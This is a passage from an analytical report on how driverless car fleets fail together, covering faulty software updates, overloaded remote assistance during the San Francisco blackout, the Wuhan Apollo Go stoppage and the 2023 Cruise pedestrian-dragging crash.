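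Operators can send some changes much faster than driving software. After the floodwater incident of April 2026, Waymo changed the maps and operating limits for all its cars on the same day, according to NHTSA. The June software for freeway work zones took two weeks. A restriction that only keeps cars off certain roads is unlikely to make them drive worse on others, so there is less reason to test it slowly. But a mistake in a map could reach every car just as quickly.

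### Tesla's version 10.3

The best-documented withdrawal of a faulty update involved cars with drivers. Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of its "Full Self-Driving" beta software to customers in an early-access programme. Despite the name, a driver must supervise the system constantly (Fox Business, *Tesla 'software communication error' prompts recall of nearly 12,000 US vehicles*). Tesla's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), lists 11,704 affected cars.

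The fault was in the connection between two chips. When a Tesla is parked in Sentry Mode, which monitors the car for theft and vandalism, one of the chips can go into a low-power sleep. In version 10.3, the chips could lose contact as the car woke up. The neural networks that process video on one of them then ran less consistently, and the software could calculate a negative speed for another vehicle, presumably as if it were coming towards the Tesla. The car would then give a false collision warning or brake hard for no reason, which could cause the car behind to hit it.

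This was a complex interaction of the kind Perrow described, because a feature for parked cars interfered with the emergency braking of moving ones. A test drive that began with both chips awake would not have revealed the problem.

Drivers began to complain on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. It switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on cars that already had the update, returned them to an earlier software version, or did both. By that evening its engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a correction, and they tested it overnight. Tesla started sending out the correction on Monday morning and decided on Tuesday to recall the cars. When it filed the report on Friday, all but 17 cars had the corrected software. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

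The episode shows how an update can spread a fault and how fast a company can withdraw it, but its relevance to driverless cars is limited because the Teslas had drivers who noticed the false braking, reported it and could take over. The drivers also made it possible to switch off emergency braking for a day, since they could still brake themselves. A robotaxi operator could not leave its cars in service with collision avoidance switched off. It would have to stop them or restore a software version it trusted.

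The school-bus fault was also harder to notice than Tesla's. The person in the driver's seat notices sudden braking at once, but a robotaxi passenger may not know that the car should have kept waiting for a bus, and an empty robotaxi has nobody aboard to report the fault.

Tesla had released version 10.3 to only a small share of its customers, which limited the harm. That group was still more than twice the size of Waymo's whole fleet in November 2026.

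### What a small first group can find

Suppose a new release contains a fault that appears on average once per 100,000 miles. The chance of seeing it at least once in n miles is 1 − e^(−n/100,000), which reaches 95 percent at about 300,000 miles. A hundred cars each driving 200 miles a day, close to the average for Waymo's cars in early 2026, would cover that distance in 15 days.

Now suppose the operator sends the release at once to the whole fleet, which Rivers puts at 4,488 cars for the November recalls. Together the cars drive almost 900,000 miles a day, so the fault appears about nine times on the first day.

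A full release reveals the fault sooner, usually within hours, though each approach needs one failure on average to reveal it. The full release does more harm because more cars are running the faulty software between that first failure and the withdrawal. If the operator needs two days to recognise the fault and remove the software, the hundred cars have 0.4 further failures on average and the full fleet has 18. Staged release adds slack, in Perrow's sense, because the operator can investigate while few cars are exposed.

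The method works much less well for rarer faults:

| Fault appears once per | Time for 100 cars to have a 95% chance of seeing it | Failures per day in 4,488 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 1.5 days | 90 |
| 100,000 miles | 15 days | 9 |
| 1 million miles | 5 months | 0.9 |
| 10 million miles | 4 years | 0.09 |

The school-bus fault was probably near the lower end of this table. If Waymo's fleet drove four million miles a week that autumn, which is likely an overestimate, the 13 known events came about once every 2.4 million miles. At that rate, a 15-day trial with a hundred cars would have had about a 12 percent chance of encountering one. The real rate was higher if the fleet drove fewer miles or if cars passed buses without anyone recording it. However high the rate, a trial during the school holidays would have found nothing, because the cars have to encounter the situations that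 trigger the fault. It therefore matters which hundred cars the operator picks and when they drive.

An operator can detect faults this rare only by adding up events across the fleet. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a blog post by Koopman that credits Kane as co-author, explains why. Suppose a company's safety argument allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one allowed or the start of a trend, and the company can't tell which from any individual car's data. Koopman and Kane therefore recommend setting a threshold rate in advance. If the actual rate exceeds it, part of the safety argument was wrong. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault in a similar way, from a rise in the rate of illegal passes.

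Staging a repair also leaves the old fault in most of the fleet for longer. If the old software fails once per 100,000 miles and the operator tests the repair on a hundred cars for 15 days, the other 4,388 cars will have about 130 failures in the meantime. If the operator instead released the repair to every car, it turned out to contain a new fault of the same frequency, and the operator withdrew it after two days, the expected number of failures would be only about 19. A slow release makes sense if a new fault might be much worse than the old one, or if the operator can avoid the old one another way during testing, as Waymo did with its freeway and flood restrictions.

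### What old miles say about new software

A fleet's safety record reflects the software the cars were running at the time. If an update changes how the cars drive, the earlier miles become weaker evidence about the cars now on the road, and the record alone can't show how much weaker.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. By the classical method, a company needs 275 million miles without a death to claim with 95 percent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher. If every update restarted the count, 4,488 cars would need ten months on the same software to drive that far, but the school-bus version lasted 11 weeks before its replacement began to arrive.

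Pooling all versions, as Waymo does, avoids the restart, but anyone who uses the combined record to predict the latest version's performance assumes that this version is no worse than the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues developed a method between these extremes, called conservative Bayesian inference. A Bayesian analysis starts with a degree of belief and adjusts it as evidence comes in. It normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and few people could justify one. The conservative version requires only a few beliefs that an assessor can defend, and gives the least favourable result from all the distributions that fit them.

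In their example, an assessor is 90 percent sure that a car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. The least favourable way to fill in the other 10 percent is to assume that the car is only just worse than a human, because such a car is the hardest to catch. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is no worse than a human is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

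where θ is 0.9, p is the human death rate per mile and ε is a hundredth of p. The confidence reaches 95 percent after 69 million miles. A car just worse than a human would have a 47 percent chance of getting that far without a death, so the clean record roughly doubles the odds in the car's favour, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1.

Then the company installs a new version. The assessor is 99 percent sure that it is no worse than the old one, and the least favourable distribution now has three parts:

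- With 89 percent probability, both versions are a hundred times safer than a human.
- With 10 percent probability, both are just worse than a human.
- With 1 percent probability, the old version was almost perfect and the new one is just worse than a human.

The 69 million old miles count against the possibility that both versions are bad. They do nothing to rule out a near-perfect old version with a bad successor, since a near-perfect car would have produced the same clean record. Only miles with the new software can do that. The number needed rises steeply with the assessor's doubt:

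| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Time for 4,488 cars | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | – | – |
| 99% | About 19 million | 3 weeks | 2.6 years |
| 80% | About 170 million | 6 months | 23 years |

At 80 percent, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had a strong independent reason to trust the old version but trusts the new one only by comparison with it. Beyond a certain length, a longer clean record for the old version can even increase the miles the new one needs. Such a record fits a near-perfect car better than a merely excellent one, which makes it more likely that the update made the car worse.

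The last column shows that a small first group of cars can't supply the evidence about deaths, though it can catch frequent faults before the full release. That evidence has to come from the whole fleet, when the public is already exposed.

The method is only as reliable as the assessor's initial beliefs. If the assessor starts out 10 percent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human, the first requirement rises from 69 million miles to 476 million. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a strong belief could rest on a simple safety monitor, separate from the neural networks, that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. It is less clear what could justify 99 percent confidence in an update, since Waymo presumably thought its August 2025 release was an improvement.

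The calculation, like Waymo's confidence intervals, assumes that events are independent, so it does not cover a faulty update that makes many cars fail in the same hour.

### Rules on updates

UN Regulation No. 156 has been in force since January 2021 and has covered all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing software updates, with a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must identify the target vehicles, confirm that the update is compatible with their configuration and assess whether it affects safety or anything the authorities approved. If it affects an approved system, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. The vehicle must check that the update is genuine and, if installation fails, restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

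That last safeguard would not have helped with either faulty update described above, because both installed correctly and then made the cars behave badly. The regulation does not require that an update go to a small group of cars first or run for a minimum number of miles before full release.

China tightened its rules in February 2025, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued a joint notice on connected and automated vehicles. Manufacturers must file an update with the ministry before sending it out. If the update fixes a safety defect, it counts as a recall, and they must also file a recall plan with the market regulator. A national standard, GB 44496-2024, adds technical requirements similar to those of the UN regulation and has applied to newly approved vehicle types since January 2026.

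The United States does not apply the UN regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule requires them to get approval before releasing an update. Their main duty is to report a safety defect within five working days of deciding that one exists. Waymo did not need NHTSA's permission for the August 2025 release or its correction, and it filed the recall report 23 days after the last car received the repair.

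## Remote assistance and cloud connections that many cars share

A robotaxi can drive for weeks between software updates, but it may need remote assistance several times in one evening. All the cars in a fleet rely on the same remote staff. In San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymo cars sent requests for advice at once that some waited at junctions for a response. In Wuhan in March 2026, about a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the road. Press reports attribute this to a lost connection to Baidu's servers, but Baidu has not published a cause.

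### One pool of staff for every city

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. None would disclose how often its vehicles request help, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Most limit their remote staff to giving advice, but Tesla's staff can also drive a car at up to 10 mph. Waymo is the only company with remote assistance staff abroad.

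Markey also asked what a vehicle does when the connection fails. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that the company's driverless trucks must stay safe if no specialist responds, whatever the reason, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. That fallback does not help a car that is still connected and only waiting for an answer, which was the problem in San Francisco.

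Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. When a car sends a request for help, Waymo's system assigns it to a free agent with the right certificate. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent then returns to a common pool to take requests from other cars. Most of the time, the car works out what to do before the agent answers.

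The agents work at four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. If one centre has an outage, its work moves to the others. This protects the fleet against a fire or a network fault at one site, but it does not add staff when the cars send more requests.

A pool of 70 agents is enough if the cars need help at unrelated times. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends a request every 30 minutes and each answer takes 30 seconds, so that 50 agents are busy on average. If the requests are independent, that number typically varies by about seven either way and rarely goes above 70. Waymo plans its staffing from forecasts by city, time of day and expected mileage, which suits this kind of variation. But a forecast based on normal days will not cover an event that makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once.

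Markey's office emphasizes latency, the time a message takes to travel between car and agent. The companies' averages ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds one way, which makes little difference when a car has been waiting for minutes. The request rates that the companies withheld would be more useful, because they would show how close the staff are to the most requests they can handle.

Agents can also give bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo that relied on incorrect information from an agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Waymo's cars can reject an agent's advice, but this one evidently followed it.

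### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The most detailed account of how robotaxis performed is a January filing by Waymo (2026) with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in driverless cars.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Before going, a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote assistance and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service. The checks had worked well in smaller outages, but Waymo had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

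Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon, and for several hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 PM it began calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions in the meantime and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM and tried to park the cars or return them to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

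Waymo does not explain why the requests surged five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set at about 5 PM that day, and darkness may have made the junctions harder to judge, but this is a guess. Traffic may also have got worse.

### 829 cars, not 1,500

829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", the Commission's term for a stop of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. That is an average of just under two stops per car, but Waymo has not disclosed how many different cars stopped. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

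Over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. At most 63 therefore ended with someone retrieving the car, which is close to the other counts. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals in all. Some of these cars had already parked out of the way.

Waymo says the figure of 1,593 may overstate the problem. Not all the stops happened at dark signals, and some cars were stuck in traffic, waiting to merge or standing behind another stationary vehicle. Waymo also argues that confirming whether a car needed the help it got would require reviewing each stop by hand.

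The count also leaves out how long the cars stood there, so a two-minute stop counts the same as a two-hour one. The 1,593 stops add up to 53 hours if the average was two minutes, and to 531 hours if it was 20. The Commission's judge had asked about the duration, but Waymo gave no figures, and its representatives declined to disclose them at a city hearing in March 2026.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stoppage event had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than four crossings per stop. The driving software could therefore handle most of the junctions, but its requests for confirmation at the others were enough to overload the staff.

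### A busy hotline and blocked fire engines

At the March hearing, the city described worse problems than Waymo did in its filing. KQED reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

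In this last case, a fire cut the power, the loss of power stopped cars, and at least one stopped car hindered the response to the fire. Perrow listed this kind of loop among the signs of complexity. SFCTA does not report how long the firefighters were delayed or what happened to the patient.

In January, Waymo wrote that it could not speculate about first responders' experience and that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the Commission's proceeding. Its representatives apologised at the March hearing. City officials have a reason to stress the harm, since they have long wanted more say over robotaxis, which the state regulates, but the incidents they described are specific.

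Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline that firefighters are supposed to call to have a robotaxi moved out of their way. The hotline was a backup for cars that could not get help by themselves, but the same surge slowed both the hotline and the cars' own requests for help.

Even when remote staff can be reached, they are sometimes unable to move a car, and fire crews then have to do it, according to Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, complained that this turns first responders into "default roadside assistance".

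### A worked example of the queue

Waymo has not published how often its cars asked for help that evening or how long an answer took, so this example uses invented figures for both. If 70 agents need 30 seconds for each request, together they can answer 140 requests a minute. If each of the 829 cars asks once every 30 minutes, about 28 requests arrive per minute. That is 20 percent of what the agents can handle, so hardly any car has to wait.

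Now suppose that the lights go out and each car requests help after every 3 minutes of driving. If agents answered every request immediately, the cars would send about 237 a minute, far more than the 140 the staff can handle. A queue forms, but a waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once requests fall to 140 a minute.

At 140 answers a minute, each of the 829 cars gets one every 5.9 minutes. It drives for 3 of those minutes and stands still for the other 2.9, including the half-minute the agent takes to answer. In general, if N cars share c agents, each answer takes s minutes, and a car drives for d minutes between questions, then the car stands still for Ns/c − d minutes each time, or for s minutes if that is longer.

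| Driving between questions | Time stopped per question | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 14 |
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 39 |
| 5 minutes | 55 seconds | 129 |
| 3 minutes | 2 minutes 55 seconds | 409 |
| 1 minute | 4 minutes 55 seconds | 689 |

When each car asks a question every 10 minutes instead of every 30, the staff have about three times as much work, but the cars' waits don't get longer. A queue forms once the interval drops below about 5.4 minutes. Below that point, each minute cut from the driving time between questions adds a minute of standing still. This could be why Waymo noticed little trouble for five hours and then a marked slowdown.

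The three-minute case is more extreme than the real event. Every stop in it lasts more than 120 seconds and would count as a stoppage event. That gives 8,400 events an hour, while Waymo had 1,593 in eleven hours, so the real surge must have been milder or shorter, or have involved fewer cars at once. The 829 cars were not all in the area at the same time. The figure of 70 agents dates from two months after the blackout and includes the emergency team, which has other work. The calculation also assumes that requests arrive at regular intervals and that a car stops whenever it requests help, although many cars resolve the question before they need to stop.

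The example also assigns all 70 agents to San Francisco, although they served every Waymo city. If the other 2,171 cars in a fleet of 3,000 each continued to send a question every 30 minutes, and agents answered strictly in order of arrival, each question would take about 7 minutes, in Phoenix as well as in San Francisco. A power cut in California could therefore delay a car in Arizona. Waymo has not reported any such effect on 20 December. It could prevent delays from spreading between cities by reserving agents for each one, but San Francisco would then have had fewer agents during the power cut.

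The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Soon after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor queue management might make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He had seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and he noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the jams. If an agent answers the second car in such a line before the first, the second car still cannot move and may have to send another request. Smith thinks this is hard to avoid if the operator treats each car as independent.

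Alternatively, Smith suggested, the power cut might have taken down the wireless network, or the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account of a backlog fits his queue explanation much better, but it does not show whether there were too few staff or the queue was badly run.

### What Waymo changed

In the three-minute example, either doubling the staff or halving the number of questions would clear the queue. Waymo has done more to reduce questions than to add staff. It can now tell the cars in a region that there is a blackout, which explains the dark signals, so they request confirmation less often. An internal alert also goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. On 20 December, Waymo suspended the service almost an hour after the surge began, and an earlier warning should shorten that delay.

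Waymo also told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further, introduced a way to rank problems by urgency and improved staffing for major incidents. Its representative could not say how many staff it had added. The fire and emergency management departments had both recommended feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into Waymo's software, but he did not commit to doing so.

Some of the city's supervisors, who make up its legislature, also objected to Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines. Waymo replied that the agents' location had made no difference in the blackout. This is plausible because the longer connection adds only about a tenth of a second each way. Supervisor Myrna Melgar raised a better objection, that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

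The changes should help in another blackout like this one, but they also carry risks. With fewer confirmations, safety at dark junctions depends more on the car's own decisions. The 7,000 crossings suggest that these decisions are good, but the cars could still request confirmation in doubtful cases during those crossings. The cars also share the blackout mark, so a mistake in it, like a mistake in the map, would affect every car in the area.

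An earthquake could be harder to handle than a blackout because it might cut off power and mobile networks together. Waymo's cars would then have to find places to pull over without advice from remote staff. One car can usually find a space at the kerb, but several hundred might be looking at the same time, on streets with rubble and heavy traffic. Smith and Matt Wansley had earlier called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and cars that obstruct the road. They want local officials to take part because they often know the most about such problems but have the least power over them.

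### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan, some in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode, 2026). Police began to receive reports at 8:57 PM, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

Baidu has not released a count of the cars affected. A traffic police officer said in a video that there were at least 100, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). 凤凰网's later *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) puts the number at 80 to 100. Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in Wuhan in late 2024, so perhaps a tenth of the local fleet stopped, or less if the fleet had grown since.

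Some riders were stuck for up to two hours. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes one of them, Lu Guanggu, who was on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. The app showed his trip as under way, and nobody answered his calls. After about 30 minutes, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. He could have opened the door but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency service responded. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, lasted nearly two hours.

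Other riders had very different experiences of the emergency line. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) quotes an account of a rider who got through in about fifteen seconds, was told there was a network fault and walked away from the car. 凤凰网 reported in August that another rider pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time, and the rider had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. As in San Francisco, many people needed the same support staff when the cars failed.

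Police reported no injuries, but Wang mentions videos of stationary Apollo Go cars that other vehicles had hit from behind, and 凤凰网 reports several such crashes. A car stopped in a fast lane at night is a hazard, so the lack of injuries was partly luck.

### What is known about the cause

The police preliminarily attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", which could mean a fault in the driving software, Baidu's servers or the connection between them. 凤凰网 reports that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" that made them stop where they were. The article does not give a source for this.

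Some evidence suggests a lost connection. Customer service blamed the network, and the recorded message gave the same explanation. Zhu Xichan, a Tongji University professor whom Wang interviewed, thought a failed connection between the cars and the servers was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. Lu's car could still drive after getting help, which suggests that its brakes, steering and basic software were working.

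But a faulty software update or setting could also have stopped many cars at once, and a screen in one of the cars showed a message about an abnormality in the driving system. It is also unclear why most of the fleet was unaffected. The other cars may have been parked, used a different server or not needed a server at the time. At least one rider could call customer service from inside the car, so the mobile network had probably not failed across the whole city, unless the emergency button uses a separate connection.

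In April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation into the stoppage. On Baidu's earnings call of 18 May, chief executive Robin Li spoke of "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" but did not mention the stoppage (*Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). By 5 September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily. In late November, 虎嗅网 still referred only to an abnormal stoppage, while Apollo Go was testing cars in one Wuhan district ahead of a staged return to commercial service.

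Without a published cause, other operators cannot check whether their fleets have the same weakness. Chinese regulators responded to the event by suspending new permits for driverless cars, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Authorisations had resumed by July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026).

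If a lost connection caused the Wuhan stoppage, there was a precedent. In 2022, groups of driverless Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco streets after they lost contact with the company's servers. Those stoppages were smaller because Cruise's fleet was small and drove mostly at night. The streets and traffic lights were normal, and nothing outside the cars would have troubled a human driver. The Wuhan stoppage seems to be of the same kind. The later blackout was different because the servers were working and human drivers faced the same dark traffic lights.

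### Why a safe stop for one car can be unsafe for many

When a driverless car cannot determine what to do, stopping is usually the cautious choice, because a stationary car will not run anyone over and the vehicles behind it can normally get past. FintecDaily reports that industry insiders defended the Wuhan cars on these grounds, saying the cars had probably run a safety check and stopped by design to protect people.

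Even one stopped car can block an ambulance. A Waymo did so in Austin during the response to a mass shooting, the day before the San Francisco hearing. When many cars stop, an ambulance is much more likely to encounter one and has a harder time getting around them.

Suppose an ambulance has to pass 20 of a city's 1,000 junctions. If a robotaxi blocks one junction at random, there is a 2 percent chance that it is on the ambulance's route, and the driver can probably go around it. If robotaxis block 100 random junctions, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one is on the route, and the detour may be blocked too. The city's police, hotline staff and tow trucks could clear one junction quickly, but now they have 100 to clear.

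The harm done by one more stopped car therefore depends on how many others have stopped, and an individual car may not have this information. An engineer who considers one car at a time will probably program it to stop and request confirmation whenever its confidence is low, since the delay does little harm. When several hundred cars have low confidence at once, it might be safer for some of them to cross slowly without confirmation. Waymo's blackout mark is a simple way to give the cars this information.

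Stopping in a traffic lane and stopping at the kerb can both count as a minimal risk condition, although they differ a lot in risk. Smith has pushed for four years to add a "floor" to the definition in SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation. This would set a minimum for how safe the stop has to be. He says a system that pauses in an active lane to wait for advice, where a human driver would not, is arguably level 3, not level 4. A level 3 system relies on a person to take over when it reaches its limits, whereas a level 4 system must handle the problem itself.

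His proposal would give companies a reason to make cars clear the lane before they wait. Clearing the lane would have removed much of the danger in Wuhan, where cars stopped on elevated roads, and Zhu likewise argues that they should have pulled over. It would have helped less at San Francisco's dark junctions, because a car at the front of a queue may have to cross the junction to reach a free space at the kerb, and it had requested remote assistance with that crossing.

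### Rules on local fallback and hotlines

China is preparing a mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems. The drafters finished the version for final approval on 16 June 2026. 凤凰网 reports that under this draft, a car with an unstable connection or no remote assistance must choose and carry out a reasonable response with its onboard system, and may not leave the problem to remote staff.

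This addresses the weakness that the press accounts describe in Wuhan, but its effect depends on what counts as reasonable. If those accounts are right, the cars were already following a local rule when they stopped, and that rule let them stop in a fast lane. A standard that accepts any controlled stop would not have prevented the stoppage. To prevent it, the standard would need something like Smith's floor, or a test in which examiners cut the connection while the car is on an elevated road.

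California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, gave operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. The dispatcher in the blackout waited about 50 minutes. The law also covers electronic boundaries that emergency services can draw around a scene to keep driverless cars out, which would reduce the need to call.

An operator can meet the 30-second limit on a normal day with a few people. To meet it in a blackout, the operator needs hotline staff who do not also handle requests from the cars, and enough of them for the worst evening. The limit covers only the time until somebody answers. If that person cannot get the car to move, the fire crew still has to push it out of the way or wait for a tow truck.

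## How one accident can stop every car: Cruise in 2023 and later suspensions

A robotaxi usually causes less trouble if it leaves the traffic lane before waiting for help than if it stops in the lane. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco tried to leave the lane while a woman was trapped underneath it. Within four weeks, Cruise had stopped all its driverless cars in the United States, although only one had been in the accident.

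Most of the detail comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise dealt with its regulators, but did not interview the regulators. The engineering firm Exponent examined what the car did. Cruise filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford's law school, says that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its published analysis is heavily redacted. The reports' account of the car's movements is based on recorded data and is more reliable than their account of what people at Cruise intended.

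### Nine seconds at Fifth and Market

The robotaxi had no passengers. It was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver, and both cars set off when the light turned green. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal.

| Seconds from robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Woman enters the crosswalk |
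| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Robotaxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | 18.6 | Robotaxi hits her, then runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | Robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | – | Robotaxi moves off, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
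| 8.8 | 0 | Robotaxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have stopped before reaching the woman if it had commanded braking as soon as she landed in its lane, but it did so half a second later. Exponent also thinks that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) gives more weight to the earlier seconds. The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way.

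The second movement is less disputed. Exponent concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Why the car moved off again

Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop and stay there after a collision that seemed severe. After one that seemed milder, the car pulled over to the outermost lane to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic.

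To judge the severity, the software used the object's tracked position just before impact to work out which part of the car had hit it. The woman was so low and so close that the lidars used for this could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and chose the milder response.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have satisfied this rule by staying where it was. But the map mislabeled the edge of the lane, and the software searched for another place to stop. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. It found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

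The car ended its pullover early only because the woman's body was holding it back. This made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and the software responded by stopping the car. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

A tracking error, a map error and a rule meant to keep traffic moving had combined to produce a result no engineer wanted, which is a complex interaction in Perrow's sense. But the result was probably foreseeable. Pedestrians do end up under cars, and a rule that moves a car after a collision has to allow for that, even if the sequence with the Nissan was unusual. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such an impact.

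The design also left no time for remote staff to step in before the car moved again. The car stood still for a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over when remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to it, within five seconds of the impact. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged this design. He recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, even if they hold up traffic. A requirement to clear the lane, such as the one Smith proposes for the definition of a minimal risk condition, would therefore need an exception for collisions.

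### The same software in 950 cars

By midday on 3 October, Cruise's engineers had established that the car had driven on with the woman underneath. They asked the company's leaders whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify grounding the cars, given their overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an extremely rare "edge case".

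It was the first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise's cars. A single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one such injury per 200 million miles to more than one per million. However rare the trigger was, the next Cruise car to encounter it would have had the same collision software.

Instead of grounding the fleet or carrying on as before, Cruise could have looked for a way to keep its cars stopped after any collision until a person had checked the cameras. This would have had little downside other than some blocked lanes.

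On 2 November, Cruise recalled 950 driving systems. It told NHTSA that a car might pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was, for example if it had hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise had written new software that would have kept the car still after the 2 October collision.

This shared defect was a potential common cause of failure and the first link between the damaged car and the rest of the fleet. However, the other cars stopped because of what Cruise did next, not because of the defect.

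### What Cruise told its regulators

News of the dragging travelled slowly inside the company. Remote assistance staff had seen the woman on the bonnet and the car pulling over, but they were contractors, and Cruise's incident team first classed the event as a minor collision. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved with her underneath, and posted this in a chat channel with 77 members. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time the company met officials later that morning.

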